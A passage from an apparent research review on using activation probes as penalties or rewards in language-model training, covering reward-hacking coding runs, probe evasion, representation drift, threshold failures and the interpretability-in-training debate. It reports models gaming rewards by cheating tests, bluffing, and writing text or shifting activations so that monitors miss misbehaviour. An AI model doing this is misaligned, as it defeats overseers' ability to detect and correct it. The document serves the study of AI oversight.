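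The signs of evasion came from other runs. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, across several kinds of monitor, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. One of these runs used the same probe to remove flagged answers from the training data instead of penalizing them. Its answers changed in style as the probe became less accurate, which may mean that the model was learning to write text that the probe missed. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one run and from another language model's description of how the answers had changed. The main text of *Steering RL Training* attributes this example to a run with the probe penalty, but the appendix identifies it as a run that removed flagged answers. The appendix must be right, because the model didn't learn to cheat in any run with the probe penalty.

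### When a penalty makes honesty pay

The rewards in this benchmark are simple enough to calculate how good a probe has to be. Let s be the share of honest attempts that pass the real tests, a the share of cheating answers that the probe flags, and f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. On average,

cheating earns 3.5 − 3a, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3f.

Honest attempts therefore earn more if

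s > 1 − (a − f).

The simulated monitor with 90% accuracy had a = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so honest attempts received more reward on average only if more than 20% of them succeeded. The starting model solved about 20% of the training problems, which is close to this threshold and fits the monitor's mixed result.

*Steering RL Training* examined the failed run and found that cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, less than a correct program but more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. So cheating was still the best option on problems that the model couldn't solve. Raising the penalty to 4 would have reduced the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have punished false alarms more heavily.

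### A larger study with live readings

About a year later, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the same researchers, Wong, Engels and Nanda, extended the benchmark to ten runs per condition and 400 updates. They applied the probes to live readings and got a much less favorable result. With a simple probe penalty, the models learned to cheat in most runs, and they ended up slightly worse at programming than before training.

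This time, Wong and colleagues fitted the main probe on general examples of deception, such as lying and flattery, rather than on cheating in this benchmark. That is closer to what a developer could do before knowing how a model will cheat. They also chose a more complex probe, because simpler ones had been sensitive to answer length. On the benchmark, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, flagged 51% of cheating answers and wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones.

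By the formula above, honesty earns more reward than cheating under such a probe only if about 59% of honest attempts succeed, far more than the starting 20%. In most of these runs, cheating would have earned more reward even if the probe's accuracy had never fallen. A second probe, fitted on cheating from three earlier runs, flagged 92% of cheating answers, with roughly 5% false alarms. That lowers the required success rate to 13%, and the second probe did suppress cheating. The formula is approximate because it uses average rates measured before training, but it gives the right result for both probes.

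The required success rate doesn't explain everything, though. Wong and colleagues also simulated a monitor with 70% accuracy by flipping the true labels at random. With a = 0.7 and f = 0.3, its required success rate is 60%, about the same as for the deception probe. Yet it suppressed cheating as well or better. One difference is that random mistakes have no pattern, so no style of answer reliably escapes the monitor, whereas a probe's mistakes depend on the text and the activations. A probe's accuracy before training is therefore only a rough guide to how it will perform as a penalty.

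### Evasive text came before changes in the activations

To find out how the probe was failing, Wong and colleagues scored the same answers twice, once using the starting model's activations and once using those of the model in training. In all the runs with a probe penalty, when the probe first missed cheating, it also missed it on the starting model's activations, so the failure came from changes in the text. The trained model's activations began to produce lower scores than the starting model's for the same text only after cheating had become common. The average difference was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

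In these runs, a frozen copy would have kept the later change in activations out of the reward, but the probe was missing the cheating before that change began.

Wong and colleagues conclude that a reward alone can teach a model to evade a probe by changing its representations, without a gradient through the probe. This can happen under a live reading if the reward reinforces accidental drift in the representations. In comparison runs that removed flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, the activations showed no such change, although some models still learned to cheat. This suggests that the penalty contributes to the change.

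However, a lower score for the same text doesn't fully prove re-encoding, because the scores of honest and cheating answers may have fallen by the same amount.

With the second probe, scores on the trained model's activations fell by 0.32 in new runs but did not fall when Wong and colleagues repeated the three runs that had supplied the probe's training data. This is puzzling because the runs differed mainly in the order of the problems. The researchers infer that a probe must fit a particular training run very closely to prevent evasion. That may be right, but three repeated runs are weak evidence. The new runs also show that activations can change in this way even while the penalty is limiting the behavior.

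Models learned to cheat less often when the penalty made up more of the reward, but the probe's scores dropped somewhat more. When the penalty rose in proportion to the score and could reach twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of the runs ended with models that wrote almost only wrong programs. Wong and colleagues found no method that fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance.

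### A correctness probe as the only reward

In the programming experiments, a correct program still earned a task reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) replaced the task reward entirely with the probe score in a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check every answer exactly.

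They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with the exact checker as the reward. A logistic regression probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning could then predict whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. They then trained the model for 100 more updates with the probe's score as the only reward, using the checker just to track accuracy.

| Update | Average probe score | Share of correct answers |
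|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points while the reward approached its maximum. On separate test problems, the share of correct first answers fell further, from 55% to 24%. In a second run, which started from a model that hadn't been trained with the checker, that share fell from 29% to 7%. In the run shown in the table, little went wrong for the first 30 updates, so a shorter experiment would have made the probe look safe.

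The probe had apparently learned to recognize a style of reasoning that often accompanied correct answers. By the end of the second run, every answer had at least three of seven features typical of this style, such as numbered steps or phrases about checking the result. Before training with the probe, the model trained on the exact checker showed this pattern in only 15% of its answers. One model, asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, reasoned in this style but gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84 instead of 25.

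This explanation is plausible, but the project doesn't prove it. The model that supplied the activations was nominally frozen, but Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced it with the latest version of the trained model every round, so changes in the activations could also have raised the reward. Scoring the final answers using the original model's activations would have shown how much of the increase came from the text alone.

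The KL penalty barely slowed the process. Its coefficient was 0.001, the same as Wong and colleagues used and a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default.

### Why a baseline would be safer

Yeung and Ramaswamy propose using the probe as a baseline instead. The exact checker would still supply the reward, and the probe would only provide the number to subtract from it before an update. For an answer i in a group of G answers to the same problem, the advantage would be

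A_i = r_i − (sum of the other answers' probe scores) / (G − 1),

where r_i is the checker's reward for that answer.

Suppose a group has two answers, one wrong and one right. The checker scores them 0.1 and 1, and the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.6. Each answer's advantage is its checker score minus the other answer's probe score, so the wrong answer's is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 and the right answer's is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. If the wrong answer were reworded to raise its probe score to 0.99, its advantage would still be −0.5, because an answer's own probe score isn't used to compute its advantage. On average, the updates are the same as without the probe, although a bad probe would make them noisier.

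It is essential not to subtract an answer's own probe score, v_i, from its reward, r_i. Otherwise the model would train on r_i − v_i and learn to produce answers that the probe scores as wrong.

The project summary describes the baseline as stable, but Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for it and never ran it. They rely only on a mathematical argument for its safety.

They also ran a version in which the reward was the checker's score multiplied by the probe's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, however high its probe score. This version caused no collapse. The share of correct first answers was 61%, compared with 58% for training on the checker alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when they counted one answer per problem.

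In Yeung and Ramaswamy's failed runs, nothing checked whether the answer was correct. This is a more obvious difference from the runs with the multiplied reward than how much "gradient access" the model has to the probe, which is their explanation. No gradient passed through the probe in any of their runs, and the multiplied reward also used the probe's score without doing harm.

This is a course report on one puzzle and one very small model, so it deserves limited weight as evidence. The collapse is convincing because it occurred from both starting points and was far too large for chance. The finer conclusions are less secure. For example, Yeung and Ramaswamy report that training made the probe's direction partly control the model's accuracy. When they pushed the activations along that direction, accuracy was 25%, compared with 17% for a random direction. But accuracy was 24% without any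 push, so most of the gap came from the random direction lowering accuracy. With about 100 prompts per condition, the gap is also only about 1.4 standard errors.

### Was an honest, well-rewarded answer easy to find?

A natural explanation for these differences is that models learn the honest behavior when it is the easiest way to get a high reward. This explanation fits the experiments only if it also accounts for the rewards that the dishonest alternatives earned.

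| Experiment | Honest answer with a high reward | Main alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, hallucinations | Retracting a claim, possible almost every time | Poor corrections that the probes overrate | Fewer false claims |
| *Steering RL Training*, programming | A correct program, about 20% of attempts at the start | Cheating that the probe misses | No cheating in three runs |
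| Wong and colleagues, programming with a deception probe | The same | The same, with a probe that missed about half | Cheating in most runs |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, arithmetic | A correct equation, 57% of answers at the start | A wrong equation in the right style | Collapse in accuracy |

Goodfire's task offered the easiest honest option, because a model that doesn't know someone's date of birth can still retract the date it made up. The 60 to 40 ratio kept the model from relying on retractions alone, but the model could always earn a good reward.

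Wong and colleagues' biography task also concerned hallucinations, but there a penalty from a hallucination probe had no effect. The model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for accuracy, quality and the number of claims, which counted double. Admitting ignorance did not add to the number of claims. Biographies filled with invented details received an average reward of 2.42. A model trained without the double weight wrote more accurate biographies, which would have received at most 1.77 under the double-weighted reward. A set of changes to the training reduced the share of invented biographies by only about 9 percentage points.

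The two tasks also differ in probe quality and model size, not only in reward. The biography probe had an AUROC of 0.68 and caught about 30% of the invented biographies that appeared in training. Goodfire's probes were much better and its model was three times as large, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of Goodfire's success came from making retraction worthwhile.

The arithmetic project shows that a reward can fail to favor honest answers even when they are common and score well. More than half of the answers were correct at the start, and the probe generally scored them highly, but a wrong answer in the right style could score just as well. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors, too, a truthful answer was always available, but a lie that the detector missed received twice the reward.

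The best direct evidence that difficulty matters comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained on easier programming problems while keeping the test problems the same. When the starting model could solve 49% of the training problems instead of 20%, the share of unmonitored runs that learned to cheat fell from 100% to 60%. With ten runs in each group, a two-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so this comparison isn't conclusive on its own. Cheating also began about 70 updates later on the easier problems, which is a clearer difference. Continuing those runs to 800 updates changed little.

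Runs with a probe penalty also cheated less on the easier problems. Easier problems give the model more chances to earn the reward without cheating before it discovers the loophole, so there is less cheating for the probe to detect. Because the effect also appeared without a probe, it doesn't show that easier problems make a probe harder to evade.

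## Which probes keep working, with and without a penalty

Representation drift can make a frozen probe less accurate even when its score plays no part in training. Measurements from 2026 suggest that this decline can be large, and that a probe's threshold often fails while the probe still ranks examples well.

### Bluffing without a probe in the reward

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic problems with GRPO. Each problem gives facts, rules and a goal, and the model has to decide whether the goal follows. It should add a proof if it answers "derivable", or a list of everything that does follow if it answers "underivable". A program checks the list.

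The reward is deliberately flawed because it gives some credit for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof. Before reinforcement learning, 77% of the model's lists were valid on problems with two-level proofs. If a valid list earns 0.62 and an unproved claim earns 0.6, an honest attempt at an underivable problem would therefore earn about 0.48 on average, while a bluff would always earn 0.6. When bluffing earned clearly more than honesty, the model went from calling 99% of underivable problems underivable to calling almost none of them underivable within 100 updates.

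The frozen probe for derivability used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the wording of the answer couldn't affect its score. Each underivable problem was a copy of a derivable one with one item changed in one rule, so there were also few surface clues.

The table gives the ranges over runs that started from the same model and ended either honest or collapsed into bluffing.

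| Runs | Honest verdicts at the end | Refitted probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, accuracy at old threshold | Frozen probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level proofs, honest | 68–100% | 97.5–99.6% | 91.2–99.6% | 0.994–1.000 |
| Two-level proofs, collapsed | 0–1% | 97.5–98.8% | 50.8–72.5% | 0.916–0.987 |
| Three-level proofs, honest | 71–97% | 88.8–90.8% | 85.0–92.1% | 0.967–0.972 |
| Three-level proofs, collapsed | 0–20% | 88.3–90.4% | 50.8–65.8% | 0.895–0.953 |

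In some collapsed models, the frozen probe did barely better than chance at its old threshold. Its scores for underivable problems had moved toward "derivable", the answer the model now gave, but mostly stayed below its scores for derivable problems. A refitted probe worked about as well as on the honest models.

The amount of training doesn't explain the shift. In four pairs of runs, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same starting model for 160 updates under each of two reward schemes with the same expected reward at the start. One rewarded only valid lists, while the other rewarded 77% of lists at random. All four models rewarded only for valid lists ended honest, and the frozen probe was 91% to 95% accurate on them. All four models rewarded at random collapsed, and the probe was 56% to 73% accurate on them. The honest models had dipped to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering, so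 the shift may well be reversible.

One possible explanation is that the probe detected both whether the goal was derivable and whether the model was about to answer "derivable". The starting model was almost always honest, so these coincided in nearly all the probe's training examples. They stopped coinciding once the model began to bluff. The shift in scores would then reflect the planned answer, and the remaining gap between the classes would reflect whether the goal was derivable. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that a frozen probe two layers earlier, and so further from the answer, kept an AUROC of at least 0.990 in all ten collapsed runs with two-level proofs. However, they chose that layer after seeing the results and had only 240 test problems.

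### When a penalty is to blame

Accuracy fell from 99% to 51% in these runs without a probe penalty. If there had been a penalty, that fall would have looked like strong evidence of evasion. AUROC was a better guide, but it also fell without a penalty, to as much as 0.08 below its level in honest runs. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fall of a few hundredths, like the 0.032 that Wehner and Fritz measured with one probe in the loss. The fall of 0.23 to 0.29 that Fel and colleagues measured relative to a control run is well outside that range.

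Comparing a penalized model with an unpenalized control can still mislead if the two end up behaving differently. In the logic experiment, the honest runs would have been a poor guide to how far the probe's scores moved in the collapsed runs. Similarly, if a penalty keeps one model honest while the control learns to cheat, a difference in the probe's accuracy may come from the difference in behavior rather than directly from the penalty.

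Learning to cheat could therefore by itself have caused part of the drop in probe scores that Wong and colleagues found on their trained models' activations. Their comparison runs without a score penalty showed no such drop, which is evidence against this.

Training without the probe term would hardly be a useful comparison for Libon and colleagues' frozen harmfulness probes, because the rest of their loss would have given the model nothing to learn.

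### Drift after routine fine-tuning

Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* is the broadest survey of drift and covers probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusal. After quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, it fell by that much in 43% of tests, and it dropped below 0.70 in 14% of tests. Fitting new probes recovered most of the loss.

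The survey has 2,520 tests, but that number overstates the evidence. Each combination of model, concept, update, layer and probe seed counts as a test, and the survey covered only two models and a handful of fine-tunes for each. Some updates were also near duplicates. For example, merging a LoRA's added weights into the model gave almost the same failures as leaving them separate.

Probe losses depended heavily on the concept. Across all updates, personal-information probes lost 0.05 or more in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for refusal probes. But refusal probes may not be this stable in general. Duan tested them on XSTest, which combines unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and found a median loss of 0.005. On the same benchmark, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes lost 8 to 10 AUROC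 points (0.08 to 0.10) after small refusal fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a larger Qwen model that Duan had also used, the loss was 8.1 points after a fine-tune on 256 examples.

More training doesn't necessarily make probes less accurate. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos applied harmful-request probes from four base models to versions of those models fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples from a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.010.

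A short calculation shows why a large rotation can do so little harm. Let d′ be the distance between the two classes' average scores, in standard deviations. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function.

If the classes form two equal round clouds, a rotation by an angle θ leaves the old probe with cos θ times the separation that a new probe gets. On the fine-tuned Llama model, a newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.930, equivalent to a separation of d′ = 2.09. A rotation of 35 degrees would keep 82% of that separation, or 1.71, and give an AUROC of 0.886. The old probe's AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.897. Some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

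Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt was long or began with "How", and they also rotated by similar amounts. The angle alone would therefore be poor evidence that training had targeted a concept.

These results mostly concern supervised fine-tuning, and there is less evidence on reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained only by reinforcement learning had barely changed from their base models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. He declined to draw a general conclusion from this. The logic experiment shows that reinforcement learning can change a probe's scores substantially when the reward concerns the concept the probe detects.

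A low average score can come from a change in the model or from an outdated probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes the two by applying an old and a refitted truth probe to both the original model and models fine-tuned to play personas. After fine-tuning, the average score fell by 0.35 with the old probe (from −0.89 to −1.24) and by 0.29 with the refitted probes (from −1.32 to −1.61), so the old probe had measured the change roughly correctly. But switching to the refitted probes lowered the original model's average by 0.43, more than fine-tuning did, so average scores from different probes aren't directly comparable.

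### Thresholds that fail while the ranking holds

Evaluating probes only by AUROC can miss failures at a fixed threshold that matter in use. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while replacing the model with an updated version. In their 18 main comparisons, which covered 16 public updates, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. Yet the share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

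A modest shift can cause this. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises all benign scores by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and 15% of benign prompts exceed it. As in the two-dimensional example, the AUROC would not change if the harmful scores rose by the same amount.

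Shire and Kim found that the average and spread of the benign scores after an update accounted for most of the change in false alarms. A model using only these two numbers matched that change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons, but in only 77% of the 22 where the false alarm rate had changed.

Resetting the probe's threshold takes little work and no new labels. It only requires running stored benign prompts through the updated model and choosing a threshold at which the probe flags 1% of them. This restored the target false alarm rate in all nine comparisons of the first group. It should also help after training against a probe if the scores of harmful and benign text have moved together, as they did in Libon and colleagues' frozen-probe runs.

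### Ten probes instead of one

Using several probes might make evasion harder, because each probe depends on somewhat different features. Wehner and Fritz used ten diverse toxicity probes, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between them. They used these probes both in the fine-tuning loss and to choose preference labels.

With ten probes in the loss, 35% of the model's responses were toxic, the same as with one. Wehner and Fritz compared three ways to combine the probes: averaging all ten scores in every batch, picking one probe at random for each batch, and using each probe in turn for a fixed number of batches. Over four penalty strengths, the average toxicity rates were 39%, 39% and 35%.

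They chose to use the probes in turn, but the evidence for this is weak. If each average covers 400 responses, the 0.04 difference between the methods is only slightly more than one standard error. At the final penalty strength, using the probes in turn gave a rate of 0.37 in this comparison and 0.35 in the main results, so repeating a run may change the result by about half as much as changing the method.

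Ten probes also make held-out probes a less independent check. By the earlier calculation, with equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.25, a loss with one probe lowers a held-out probe's raw value a quarter as far as the training probe's. If training moves the activations against the sum of ten such probes, each training probe's fall is proportional to

1 + 9 · 0.25 = 3.25,

because the probe overlaps fully with itself and by a quarter with the other nine. A held-out probe's fall is proportional to 10 · 0.25 = 2.5, which is 77% as far. The more probes there are in the loss, the closer training comes to moving the activations along the direction they all share, and held-out probes fitted to the same concept depend on that direction too.

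Wehner and Fritz's measurements resemble this pattern. With one probe in the loss, the training probe's AUROC fell about three times as far as the held-out probes'. With ten, the falls relative to plain fine-tuning were almost equal, at 0.016 and 0.014. The differences are too small and noisy to confirm the calculation, which concerns raw values rather than AUROC, but they do show why a similar fall in training and held-out probes needn't come from ordinary drift.

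In preference training, the ten probes' average score only determined the labels, so this calculation doesn't apply. Averaging could still help by canceling errors peculiar to one probe. After DPO, held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.994 when ten probes labeled the data and 0.938 when one did. Wehner and Fritz describe this as a 90% reduction in error, but if the AUROCs were computed from the same 100 responses as the toxicity rates, the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. Toxicity was no lower with ten probes than with one.

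They conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when a developer can refit a probe after training. This seems right for their toxicity experiments, but it applies only to monitoring the finished model, because refitting at the end does not improve the signal during training.

### What held-out and refitted probes can detect

If a held-out probe still works when the training probe fails, the damage is probably specific to the training probe. If both fail, the result is harder to interpret. The model may no longer represent the concept, the representation may have shifted along a direction both probes share, or ordinary drift may have affected every probe fitted before training.

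Refitting can help settle this, but it needs reliable labels for the concept. In the logic experiment, a program could supply exact labels, but labels for dishonesty are often scarce.

Developers can get around this by labeling cases where the truth is known, such as lies that a model tells on instruction, but a probe fitted on those cases may not work on others. Libon and colleagues fitted new probes on instructed lies and tested them on the MASK honesty benchmark. The AUROC was only 0.73 on the original model and fell slightly, to 0.69, on a model trained against nonlinear dishonesty probes. On other instructed lies, it was 0.99 both before and after training. A refitted probe should therefore be compared with one fitted in the same way on the starting model.

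Duan tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so the frozen probe can read the mapped activations. In a subset of 216 tests, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70.

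The map is less reliable at restoring a threshold. Shire and Kim tried two versions of the map in 27 tests. The false alarm rate was still off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with a general linear map, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations. Users would need to reset the threshold after applying the map.

In principle, such a map could also help after training against a probe. In the two-dimensional example, where training moves the misbehaving state from (1, 1) to (0, 1), copying the second coordinate into the first puts the signal back where the frozen probe can detect it. Duan's tests covered only routine updates, so they don't show how well the map would work after training with a loss designed to push activations away from the probe.

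Another way to limit drift is to build a probe on something other than raw activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tested probes that use the similarity between a text's activations and those of reference texts, called anchors. If the updated model processes the anchors again, a rotation of all the activations leaves these similarities unchanged. In the larger Qwen model, one version of these probes lost only 0.1 to 1.2 AUROC points on average after the refusal fine-tunes. Being unaffected by rotation doesn't protect these probes against a penalty, though, because a gradient through the probe could still change the similarities.

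### Other layers and nonlinear probes

A probe at another layer can show whether the damage is local, and the check is stronger when that layer is far from the layer whose probe is in the loss. Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so a shift at layer 19 also reaches layer 20 unless something cancels it, and two neighboring probes may fail together.

Libon and colleagues refitted a linear harmfulness probe at every layer throughout training. It worked well almost everywhere, whether they kept the training probe frozen or continuously updated it. When they instead trained a new probe from scratch after each update, some later layers became harder to monitor, although the best layer still gave AUROCs close to the original. Reporting only the best layer can hide a decline at other layers.

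Nonlinear probes can detect arrangements that linear ones miss, but they have more parameters and are easier to overfit. Success on new examples is therefore better evidence than a good fit to the training data. Libon and colleagues' runs with the 16-boundary probe showed that this flexibility doesn't make a frozen probe hard to evade.

New linear probes could still detect the concept after models were trained against a frozen nonlinear probe with 16 boundaries. Their AUROC was 0.85 in Mistral and 0.87 in Llama, down from 0.88 and 0.89. With continuously updated probes, using anywhere from one to 64 boundaries made little difference to the balance between harmfulness and general ability in Mistral.

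### Combining scores across tokens

The way a probe combines tokens can matter as much as the shape of its boundary. In a stress test by Gupta and Jenner (2025), probes that average over tokens failed more often than max-pooled probes or attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. This fits the earlier 64-token example, where averaging missed a short bad passage that taking the maximum caught.

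But taking the maximum doesn't protect against ordinary drift. If every token's score rises by the same amount, so do the average and the maximum, and either threshold may need resetting. The maximum is also more sensitive than the average to drift in a single token. If training raises the score of one common formatting token by 3, the average over a 500-token answer rises by 0.006, while the maximum can rise by as much as 3 and cause a false alarm on every answer that contains the token.

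A probe on the last token of the prompt, like the one in the logic experiment, runs before the model writes its answer, so the wording of the answer can't lower its score. But it also can't detect a fault that arises only while the model is writing. Moving the probe to the answer doesn't prevent drift. When Duan tested probes on the models' responses, they lost about as much AUROC as the prompt probes, or more.

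## The dispute over using probes in training

AI safety researchers were arguing about whether to train on a model's internals before most of these experiments were run. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that optimizing against an interpreted thought "optimizes against interpretability". The argument picked up again in early 2026, when Goodfire presented such training as its long-term aim. The participants disagree about how easily training defeats a probe and how much a developer loses when it does.

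### A ban on training with interpretability tools

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave the strictest rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He says developers may train a model on its output, but never on the method that produced it or on what interpretability techniques reveal about that method. Otherwise, he argues, the model learns to hide its reasoning from those techniques, and developers can no longer detect misbehavior when they most need to.

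His prediction holds up well when the gradient passes through a frozen probe. Libon and colleagues' models brought the probe's loss to zero and kept complying with harmful requests. Results are mixed when the probe's scores are used as labels or rewards. Yeung and Ramaswamy's model reached nearly the maximum probe score while its accuracy collapsed, but Prasad and colleagues' model made somewhat fewer false claims. Since training doesn't always defeat the probe, the case for an absolute ban on training with probes has to rest on how bad it would be to lose a working probe.

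In most of the experiments, a refitted probe could still detect the concept, so the loss of detection was limited. But refitting requires reliable labels, which are scarce for dishonesty. The case for banning probes from training is therefore strongest for the faults that are hardest to judge from text, but those faults are also what make probes attractive.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *Steering RL Training*, thinks the ban singles out internals unfairly. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post from early 2026, he argues that all training pushes a model toward some imperfect stand-in for good behavior, such as an answer that looks good to a judge. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, would extend the ban. He also opposes training on judged outputs because it rewards bad behavior that looks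 good, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 post on the debate.

Bronson Schoen gave the best answer to Nanda in the comments. Schoen argued that a developer who trains on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, while one who trains on activations and stops seeing misbehavior has nothing further to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that nonlinear probes might still work if linear ones fail. Libon and colleagues' results partly support Nanda, since even new linear probes worked after their training.

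*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes a softer rule, under which developers run their evaluations on the version of the model from before the interpretability training and publish that version as well. It argues that the harm comes from repetition. Training removes the bad behaviors that a tool catches, further training produces new ones, and after many rounds the bad behaviors that remain are the ones the tool misses. Under the proposed rule, the tool stays reliable for the earlier version, but that version may behave differently from the one most people end up using.

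### Keeping one measure out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI forecasting, supports a narrower restriction. He thinks developers may train on a measure of good behavior, including one based on the model's internals, as long as they keep a sufficiently different measure for checking the result.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes an example by Matt MacDermott that shows the value of such a check. Suppose that 10% of training runs produce a well-behaved model, and that a test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of the rest. If the developer discards every model that fails, half of the remaining models are well behaved, because well-behaved models that pass and other models that pass each make up 9% of all runs. If the developer instead adds the test to the loss and models can easily get around it, they all pass and the share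 of well-behaved models stays at 10%.

Filtering takes a lot of compute, though, because only 18% of the runs pass and getting one acceptable model takes between five and six runs on average. The example also assumes that training on the test doesn't improve behavior. If such training raised the share of well-behaved models above 50%, it would beat filtering.

With the same numbers, filtering with two tests that make independent mistakes leaves 90% of the accepted models well behaved. If the developer instead trains on one test and filters with the other, training has to raise the share of well-behaved models from 10% to 50% to reach the same 90%, provided that the other test works as before. But if the probes are correlated, training on one can also help misbehaving models pass the other. If they then pass it half the time, training has to raise the share to 83%.

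Keeping a probe out of training doesn't necessarily make it a different enough measure. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes declined slightly, about as much as the ten used in the loss. Refitting doesn't always help either, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found with their lie detector. If a model has learned to write lies that resemble honest answers, a new probe trained on the same kind of data may well make the same mistakes. Following Kokotajlo's rule would then mean using something other than a probe, such as a program that checks answers or a comparison with facts the model didn't know the developer had.

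One commenter on Nanda's post argues that training with a loss term, which sends the gradient through the probe, will mostly just break that probe. A model that learns through rewards to avoid triggering one probe, the commenter argues, may avoid triggering others too. The experiments fit this to some extent. Refitting the probe recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy after Fel and colleagues' training with a loss term, but didn't help detect lies after Hollinsworth and colleagues' training with a reward. The experiments involved different models and faults, so the comparison is weak. But it suggests that a reward may be harder to evade than a loss term and may also leave the model harder to check afterwards.

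*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes a more optimistic case for using several measures at once. It argues that if the measures are varied enough, good behavior may be the easiest way to satisfy them all, and developers could then plausibly train on every one. Wehner and Fritz found that training against ten probes reduced toxicity no more than training against one, but this is a poor test of the idea because all ten were linear toxicity probes at the same layer. A better test would combine a probe with measures of the text and of the outcome.

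### When good behavior is easier to learn

Nanda's argument for using probes in training starts from the observation that gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution. If a model can do well on its task only by breaking an intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if the task also has an acceptable solution, the intervention can be much less robust, because it only has to be harder to break than that solution is to learn.

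He cites his own work on concept ablation fine-tuning as evidence that this works to some extent. That method removes unwanted concept directions from the activations during training, to influence which of several possible generalizations the model learns from the data. It doesn't penalize a probe's score, so it only indirectly supports training against probes.

The reinforcement learning experiments are closer to his argument and mostly support it. Goodfire's model could always earn a good reward by retracting a claim. In Wong and colleagues' programming runs, fewer models learned to cheat when the problems were easier, although the same was true without a probe.

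In Libon and colleagues' frozen-probe runs, harmless answers were an acceptable solution, but the models shifted their activations instead. The argument therefore needs a further condition. When the gradient passes through the probe, the acceptable solution must be easier for the model to reach than such a shift.

Nanda is more worried about probes that developers refit every hundred steps or so. He expects them to change behavior more effectively than frozen probes, but also to produce models that no probe can read well. A commenter questioned this, arguing that if a model evades one linear probe by moving the concept to another direction, it will probably do the same with the next probe, so refitting shouldn't add much risk. Nanda answered that repeated refitting creates pressure against any probe being able to read the concept, and will eventually make that impossible.

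So far, the evidence supports Nanda's first prediction better than his second. Libon and colleagues found that training against updated probes changed behavior much more than training against frozen ones, and new linear probes still worked afterwards, though less well at some later layers. But they trained for at most 50 updates, and Nanda is worried about what happens eventually. The toy network shows that a model can hide a feature from new linear probes.

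He also argues that the check some people want to protect may not be worth much yet. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and thinks interpretability hasn't yet proved useful in practice, except in probes for misuse. This makes losing a probe less harmful for now, but it also weakens the case for training on one, because a detector that isn't good enough for an audit will make plenty of mistakes that a model can exploit.

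### Reward and belief in the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI systems might work, agrees with Mowshowitz about language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, from early February 2026, he calls the straightforward version of this training "almost definitely a very bad idea". He would make an exception only if interpretability tools became so thorough that a model's bad thoughts could not go undetected, which he considers unlikely.

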